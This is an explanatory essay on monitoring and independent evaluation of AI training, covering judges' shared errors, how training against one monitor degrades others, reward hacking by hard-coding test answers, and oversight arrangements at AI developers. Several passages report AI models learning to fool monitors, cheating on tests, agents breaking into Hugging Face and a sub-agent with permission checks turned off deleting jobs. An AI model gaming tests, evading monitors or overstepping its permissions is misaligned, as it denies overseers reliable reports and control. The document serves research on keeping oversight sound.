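Shared errors can inflate scores when one model grades another. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 70. Both are right on 68, and on 14 others they give the same wrong answer. A judge that marks by its own answers will pass 82 of the weaker model's answers, so the weaker model appears better than the judge. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

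Goel and colleagues put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once for free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate a CAPA score for each pair of model and judge. Nine judges then each marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

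All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explains part of this, since capable judges resemble capable models. But after allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Excluding the judge's own answers doesn't remove the bias, because the judge also favours other models that make the same mistakes.

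In a training loop, a biased grader can give too much reward to answers that share its mistakes. If the monitor comes from the same family of models as the grader, it will probably overrate the same answers. A developer who sees the reward and the monitor's score rise together may take this as confirmation, when both scores reflect the same error.

### Choosing a panel

One remedy for shared mistakes is to choose monitors whose errors have little in common, but this can mean choosing bad monitors. Two independent monitors that each miss 40% of bad answers will together miss 16%, while a single good monitor might miss only 10%.

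*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found a similar trade-off among language-model monitors. Weak monitors often made different errors, but monitors good enough to use tended to make similar ones. The average correlation within a panel barely predicted how much the panel would improve on its members, and no panel chosen only for uncorrelated errors beat the single best monitor.

The study cites earlier work in which panels did beat their individual members, so panels can be worth using. But the gain may shrink as monitors improve, so a developer should measure it again with the monitors it plans to use. The developer should also compare the panel with its best member at the same false-alarm rate, because a panel that flags more good answers can catch more bad ones without being better at telling good from bad.

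### Training against one monitor and testing the others

Two monitors that make different mistakes at first may both get worse as the model trains. In the discussion around *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post in favour of training on some measures of good behaviour while holding others back, a commenter proposed testing this. A researcher would train a model against one of several methods of detecting misalignment, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

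Researchers have run small versions of this experiment. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, describes one in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where the model could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. In each training run, one monitor's suspicion score reduced the reward, and the researchers tested how well the other monitors still worked.

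They used a weak language model (Claude Haiku 3) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat) as monitors, either with or without access to the CoT. They also used two probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations. To see how well a monitor separated cheating from honest answers, they calculated

*d′* = (average score for cheating − average score for honest answers) ÷ standard deviation.

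Most monitors got slightly worse even when none of them was in the reward, so the researchers subtracted this loss. After this correction, training against a probe appeared to make all the language-model monitors worse, and training against the weak language model made the probes worse. Training against the strong monitor seemed to make most of the others better, perhaps because the model being trained rarely fooled it.

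If a held-out monitor's scores for cheating drop but stay above its scores for honest answers, a lower alarm threshold can repair it. No threshold can fix the problem if the two sets of scores move closer together. In one run, training against the weak monitor reduced the separation between the strong monitor's two sets of scores (*d′*) from 3.75 to 1.25, mainly because its scores for honest answers rose. The chance that a cheating answer scored higher than an honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

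The study tested one small model on one kind of task, and many of its estimates have wide error bars. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted which monitors would damage which others. Because the damage usually built up gradually, they suggest checking held-out monitors several times during training. But a developer who keeps adjusting the run in response to these checks is selecting on the held-out monitors too.

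In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that training a model against one judge also made other companies' judges less accurate at recognising cheating. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a larger Qwen judge. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training, made by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These losses were roughly 70% to 80% as large as the training judge's, though with only three runs the true losses could be considerably smaller or larger. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the losses.

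Wong and colleagues also compared real monitors with simulated ones whose only errors were random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because they follow no pattern, but it can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they tend to repeat. Two monitors with the same accuracy before training can therefore differ greatly in how long they stay effective.

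Training against one monitor doesn't always damage the others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. Models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy them and remained harmful. When the probes were repeatedly updated, harmful answers became rarer, and a reasoning model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

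The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models, using the same labelled examples as during training. A new probe gave a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% or 89% before training. For dishonesty, the figure was 98% or 99%, compared with 99% before training. This is good evidence that the models still contained the information, although detecting it took new probes. The researchers didn't test whether another kind of monitor would still work without adjustment.

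### Another model, other evidence or a human reader

Using another model as the monitor is the cheapest option, and the evidence suggests it should come from a different developer and have a different base model. This probably removes some shared mistakes, but capable models still tend to make similar ones, and damage can spread from one model to another. The monitor's capability seems to matter at least as much as its origin. In Wong and colleagues' tests, the judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy when the model trained against them.

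Monitors that use different evidence should share fewer mistakes if whatever hides a fault from one leaves it visible to the other. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a program that undid the model's edits to the tests kept revealing cheating after the CoT monitor had almost stopped finding it. The program didn't depend on how the model described its work. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports runs in which the model still cheated while a monitor's score was at its lowest, and recommends checking behaviour with a method kept outside training.

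Monitors that look different can still depend on the same evidence. In the Aether experiment, the researchers passed the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes read that copy's activations rather than the trained model's own. A change in the text could therefore mislead the probes and the language-model monitors together. A record of whether a customer's problem went away would be a more independent source, as long as the model being tested didn't write it.

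A human reader has a different background from any model, but there is little direct evidence on how much this makes their errors differ. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. Two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This might reflect mistakes that the models shared and a person would notice, but some of it may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. If models and people made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would be 0.5 even though the models shared no mistakes.

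People can share the errors of a reward based on human feedback, as ChatGPT's users did when they favored the flattering update in A/B tests. A human reviewer should read the original answers before seeing any monitor's verdict, because someone who reads only a model's summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

A developer can measure how much its own monitors' errors overlap if it has a set of answers it knows are bad. With 200 such answers and two monitors that each miss 10%, independent monitors would both miss about two, while monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about eleven. The bad answers should come from the current model where possible, and the developer has to identify them without relying on either monitor, because a set made up only of answers that one of the monitors caught can't include any that both missed.

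## Who should run the channel, and with what powers?

A developer could own and run every monitor described so far. Its managers would then decide which results to publish and which to act on, as OpenAI's managers did when they launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. Institutional independence gives people outside the company control over some of those decisions. Few arrangements remove the developer's control completely, so it helps to consider each decision separately.

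### Five powers

Someone has to appoint the evaluator, and someone has to pay for the work. Someone also decides what the evaluator may see and publish, and whether a finding stops training or release.

Whoever appoints the evaluator can bias the result, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model flatters users in 3% of its answers, and five evaluators, each using a defensible method, would put the rate at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A developer that knows roughly how strict each one is can hire the most lenient, and the published rate will be 1%. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, the published rate would be right on average.

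Payment creates a similar pressure, because an evaluator that depends on a client's fees may lose them by reporting bad news. A fee can also be too low to cover a proper test.

Access limits what an evaluator can find. An evaluator who sees only a finished model's answers can't discover that a grader read the chain of thought during training. The right to publish determines whether customers, regulators and other researchers hear about a finding. If only the developer can delay a release, it may release the model despite a published warning.

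Deeper access usually makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer. Anyone can test a released model and publish the results without asking permission. But the developer controls the training data, the reward code and the staff's internal discussions, so an outsider needs its consent to read them and usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. The evidence is also harder to share, so readers have to take more on trust.

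### Evidence from Gujarat's factories

The best causal evidence on appointment and payment comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to file a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

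The system already had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories that stayed in this system said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the necessary visits and laboratory tests cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

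The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could not compete for the audits themselves.
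- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers arranged similar checks at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Relative to the check measurements, readings under the reform were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those in the old system.

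The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The audit reports alone might have shown little change, because more honest auditors raise the reported figures while cleaner factories lower them. The researchers could detect both effects because they had measurements that didn't come from the auditors.

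Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no checks, and even with checks, auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win business by being known as lenient. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

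The factories also had a reason to care about honest reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in important ways. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants in the first year, and everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and few organisations can evaluate them. There is also no comparable agreed way to measure alignment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside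 the test settings.

The kind of bias may differ as well. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff worry about AI risk, so false reports seem less likely than cautious wording or a narrow choice of questions. Checking each answer for accuracy wouldn't reveal that an evaluator had agreed not to ask the most awkward question.

Central payment should still carry over fairly well. All developers could pay into a fund that hires the evaluators, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing one company. Random assignment is harder with so few qualified organisations, but the fund could choose at random from a shortlist.

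Return visits may be even easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions can change in ten days, while a second team can run the same test on the same saved model or read the same logs. If an evaluator had distorted ten results and the team repeated a random fifth of the evaluator's tests, the team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of the ten. The checks would also help honest evaluators find mistakes in their methods.

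Penalties are the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because a regulator could act on the audits. An AI developer that invites an evaluator may get bad publicity from a critical report, but it faces no automatic penalty.

### NASA's separate lines

Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. AI companies could look to NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme for an example of evaluators with much deeper access. In that programme, engineers other than the original developers examine important software throughout its development. They check whether the software meets its requirements (verification) and whether it meets the needs of the mission (validation).

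NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its three-part definition of independence from the IEEE, an engineering society. Technical independence means that the evaluators form their own understanding of the problem instead of adopting the developers' view. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the evaluation and chooses what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the development organisation doesn't control the evaluators' budget, so a project manager can't cut their funds in response to an awkward finding.

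NASA also limits a project's ability to avoid scrutiny. Its inspector general reports that the Office of the Chief Engineer selects projects for IV&V each year, concentrating on those where failure seems most likely and would do the most harm. If a project wants to reduce the requirements, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance must ensure that the change doesn't compromise the evaluators' independence, according to the agency's software handbook.

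An AI company could copy much of this without hiring anyone from outside. Its monitoring team could have a budget that the head of training doesn't control, choose which training runs to inspect, and report directly to the board. The training staff would give the team access but have no say in its findings.

The team would still depend on the company as a whole, just as NASA's evaluators depend on NASA. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent verification and validation when they ought to expand it. An AI company racing a competitor would face the same pressure. We also can't tell from NASA's example how many failures the programme prevents, because nobody randomly assigned projects to receive it.

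### Internal teams and outside reviewers

Internal teams usually have the best access and the most direct influence over a release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests looked good. But managers who give a team the power to block a launch can also overrule the team or take that power away, and the public may never hear about the disagreement.

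Some companies give a separate body the right to bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should do so next time.

Anthropic has also published a review of its risk assessment by one of its Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes. The model wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supports, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident the model rated among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Publishing them counts in Anthropic's favour, but a Claude model may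 share the errors of the models it assesses, and Anthropic controlled both the reviewer and the publication.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions it planned for the public version. METR could therefore judge whether Anthropic had removed anything readers needed.

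Such reviewers can disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. The evidence included a survey about how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. It published both its original review and an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed.

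A reviewer who mainly assesses a developer's argument is badly placed to find an error that the developer hasn't noticed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report that METR received in early March, but the chain-of-thought leak became known only when Anthropic disclosed it in April.

Testing the systems directly can reveal more. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to defeat a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. A METR employee did the first at Anthropic, and someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research later did the second at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. This is useful evidence that outsiders can add something to a capable internal team, although METR is judging its own work.

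Time can limit an investigation as much as access does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, and that two further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could at least publish these limits along with their findings.

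### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that month, and in October it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

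Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

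This is the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

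METR used its new position to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. So redaction categories that look narrow in a contract can still cover most of the evidence.

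METR used its right to describe the redactions to include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the argument rests on hidden evidence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't examine that evidence to judge whether METR chose the best one, as they could with ordinary public research.

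METR has some protection because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months during 2026 and doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive. Accenture, however, had already set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

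Accenture may still do careful work, and as a large consulting firm it can supply staff that a small nonprofit doesn't have. But Anthropic's own post says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture may meet that standard, because it is much larger than its Anthropic business, but it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. That makes the arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one.

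### OpenAI's narrower programme

According to ITPro, OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, and their access depends on the assessment. It can include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR is to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce is to look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

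This is much more than testing a finished model, but critics say it isn't the access of an employee. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work will be less extensive than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reports. Apollo will spend four months working within the company, but OpenAI can withhold information from it on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

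Assessors' access to staff is a particular difficulty. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about what they learn informally. It also pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and said it expected to deepen the relationships.

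The restriction matters because an assessor who reads only approved documents and speaks only to approved people could miss a warning like the GPT-4o testers' doubts, which were apparently shared only on Slack.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't easily determine who is right, but a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators, agreed in advance, would protect both the employees and the company's legitimate secrets.

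OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for some of these problems, under headings for dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Cooling-off periods deal with a risk that payment rules don't cover, which is that an evaluator who hopes to join the company next year may be reluctant to embarrass it now.

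### What governments require

Soon after the September promises, six companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee is to receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text.

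Reporting to the board is better than reporting to the head of training, because the board can overrule the people responsible for a launch. Otherwise the accord leaves most of the five powers with the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The published layers don't specify who should pay the auditor or whether the results will be public. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims that the deal has a "giant loophole", though her firm sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements.

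The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model when it can't establish compliance from the developer's documents, or when it needs to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

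Under the Act, the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor decides whether a finding has consequences. But the powers it grants mainly concern models on the European market, so they are better suited to problems in a released model than to drift during training. The Act also protects trade secrets, which limits what the public will learn.

The accompanying voluntary code of practice relies more on developers. It asks them to choose independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions that include failing to find a qualified one.

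Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register can help remove dishonest auditors, but Gujarat already certified its auditors and still got false reports. An early version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. If developers could choose between several such organisations, the most lenient might attract the most business.

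The table compares some of these arrangements with the two older models.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | What evaluators can see | Where findings go | Who can halt or restrict the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers assigned auditors at random; a central fund paid | Emissions during scheduled visits | The plant and the regulator | The regulator |
| NASA's IV&V | NASA selects projects; the project doesn't control the budget | Software throughout development | The project and other parts of NASA | NASA's managers |
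| METR at Anthropic | By agreement with Anthropic; METR has its own funds | Most of what internal risk assessors see | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic appoints and pays | Less than METR so far | Publication rights more limited than METR's | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The company appoints; the accord sets no rule on payment | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The company |
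| EU evaluations | The Commission | The model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission, with protection for trade secrets | The Commission, for models on the EU market |

Of these arrangements, only the EU's rules let the body that evaluates a model also restrict or withdraw it. Separating the two roles may be sensible, because a person who both measures a problem and imposes the penalty has more power to abuse and more reason to fear a mistake. In Gujarat, accurate auditors were effective because a regulator could act on what they reported. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but under the present terms only Anthropic can pause one of its training runs.

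### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have serious reasons for limiting outsiders' access. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. If rivals could copy a training method from a safety report, publishing the report might increase the risk it was about. Evaluators may also work with several competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture for this reason, though it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

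More access also creates more ways for attackers to steal a model or its secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit may still be an easier target than the company it evaluates.

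Some precautions reduce these risks without hiding the evidence from evaluators. METR's embedded staff use Anthropic's computers, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded staff's work. OpenAI provides a secure environment on site. Protecting confidential data in these ways doesn't justify stopping an evaluator from stating a conclusion or from saying that it rests on evidence the public can't see.

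Secrecy can hide embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones, and readers can't tell which a redaction covers. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and publish assessments promptly, and that evaluators disclose the limits on their access. The developer could also let a second approved team, which it didn't choose, read the full evidence and say whether the evidence supports the first team's conclusion. Like Gujarat's return visits, this would check the first team's work, and it would reveal no more to the public.

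Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate how much of its accounts the examiner may read.

Independent evaluation also costs money and takes time from the staff who explain a company's systems to outsiders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The Gujarat trial suggests that saving money on the evaluator's fee can make an audit worthless, since many of the factories' cheap audits apparently left out the measurements they were supposed to pay for. A levy on all the leading developers could cover realistic fees without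 making each evaluator depend on one client. It would also prevent a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals by buying a cheaper audit.

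## How is a channel kept working, and what should follow an alarm?

Even an outside evaluator with its own funding and full access depends on tests, judges and logs, all of which can deteriorate. The people who run a monitoring channel therefore have to check the channel as well as the model. They also need to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm.

### Tests that leak and judges that change

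Held-out tests lose their value when developers train on them, which can happen even at a company that tries to prevent it. According to The Next Web, a Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly.

Outside evaluators usually expose a test by running it, because they send the prompts to the developer in plain text. MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see. The method used hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what code it is running, and required special engineering. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

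Even a sealed test needs new prompts from time to time, and the new ones may be harder. A saved reference model can show whether they are. Suppose this model flatters users in 3% of its answers to the old prompts and 5% of its answers to the new ones. If the latest model also scores 5% on the new prompts, it is no more flattering than the reference. Without the reference, its score would look like a two-point rise. But someone has to keep the old model secure and in working order, and pay to run it on every new test.

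Model judges can change without warning when their suppliers update them. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people label before monitoring starts. Suppose a judge flags 2% of a model's answers one month and 4% the next. If it also flags twice as many anchors, the judge has probably become stricter. If its verdicts on the anchors haven't changed, the cause is more likely to be the model or its users.

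Anchors also help when a channel has to replace its judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying the new judge on the anchors before it scores anything important. If the new judge shifts every score by about the same amount, a simple correction is enough. If it ranks the anchors differently, the channel has to rescore its old answers. If it can't tell better answers from worse ones, the channel shouldn't use it.

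Freezing the judge avoids these changes, but a frozen judge goes out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) finds that judges trained on older responses struggle to evaluate responses from newer, stronger models. Retraining on newer responses helps a lot and does little harm to the judge's performance on older ones. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can also begin to agree less with people because users start asking for different things. Old anchors can't reveal this, so people have to keep labelling fresh cases, which is slow and expensive.

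Building the new judge from the model it will monitor is risky. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments with activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Some models in the experiments had a fixation on Italian food, and others had one on military submarines. An oracle built from a model with one fixation tended to miss that fixation but caught the other. A copy saved before the drift began should be a better starting point, although it may interpret the monitored model less accurately as the two grow apart.

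### Testers whose standards move

Human testers change too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on the comparison site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Voters compared answers from two anonymous models and could choose one, call a tie or say both were bad. The study covered only pairs of models that never changed.

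For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that received many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher, as far as network addresses could identify them. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they preferred the stronger model as often as before.

A rating can also stay the same while the models change. Of all votes on Arena, 19.4% were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although Chen and colleagues estimate that the average later model would score about 78% against the average earlier one. Arena voters' standards rose, but testers who get used to flattery could become more lenient.

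To correct for shifts in their standards, testers can judge some old, unchanged models in every session. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models' pairs to correct each model's trend, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. If a quarter of each session is spent on old models, testers need a third more time to judge the same number of new answers. The correction assumes that standards shift equally for every model. If testers have become used to flattery in particular, the old answers have to include some flattering ones.

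### Who keeps the logs

After an alarm, investigators need a record of what happened, and the team or AI system they are investigating may be able to change it. A separate group should therefore hold the logs in a store where the training team and its models can add entries but can't alter or delete them. Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, and an outsider can keep a copy of the latest hash. Anyone who edited an old entry would have to recompute every later hash, and the last one would no longer match the outsider's copy.

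These precautions can't help with events that nobody logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of that report, describes an employee whose AI use wasn't logged and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Comparing the monitoring log with a separate count can expose such gaps. If a cluster's own records show a million agent runs and the log contains 990,000, someone should look for the other 10,000.

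Separate custody costs money and creates another store of private data that attackers might steal. Someone must also decide how long to keep the data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which may upset customers who expected it to keep nothing. But some faults take much longer than 30 days to discover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so Anthropic could review the 133 million exchanges afterwards only because it still had the transcripts.

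### Planting cases the channel should catch

The easiest way to find out whether a channel is running is to plant a case that it should flag. One planted exchange a day would have exposed Anthropic's fault within a day. The lack of flags was also suspicious. When Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed the human messages, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, more than three a day. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the models.

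Each kind of traffic needs its own planted cases. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitors weren't running during evaluations. A planted case in ordinary coding work wouldn't have revealed that gap.

Estimating the miss rate takes many more cases. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 planted cases before the rise and 200 after it, by the formula used earlier to compare two rates. The cases also have to test the whole channel. If the monitor flags 90% of them, a later filter keeps 70% of those, and human reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, only about half reach someone who can act.

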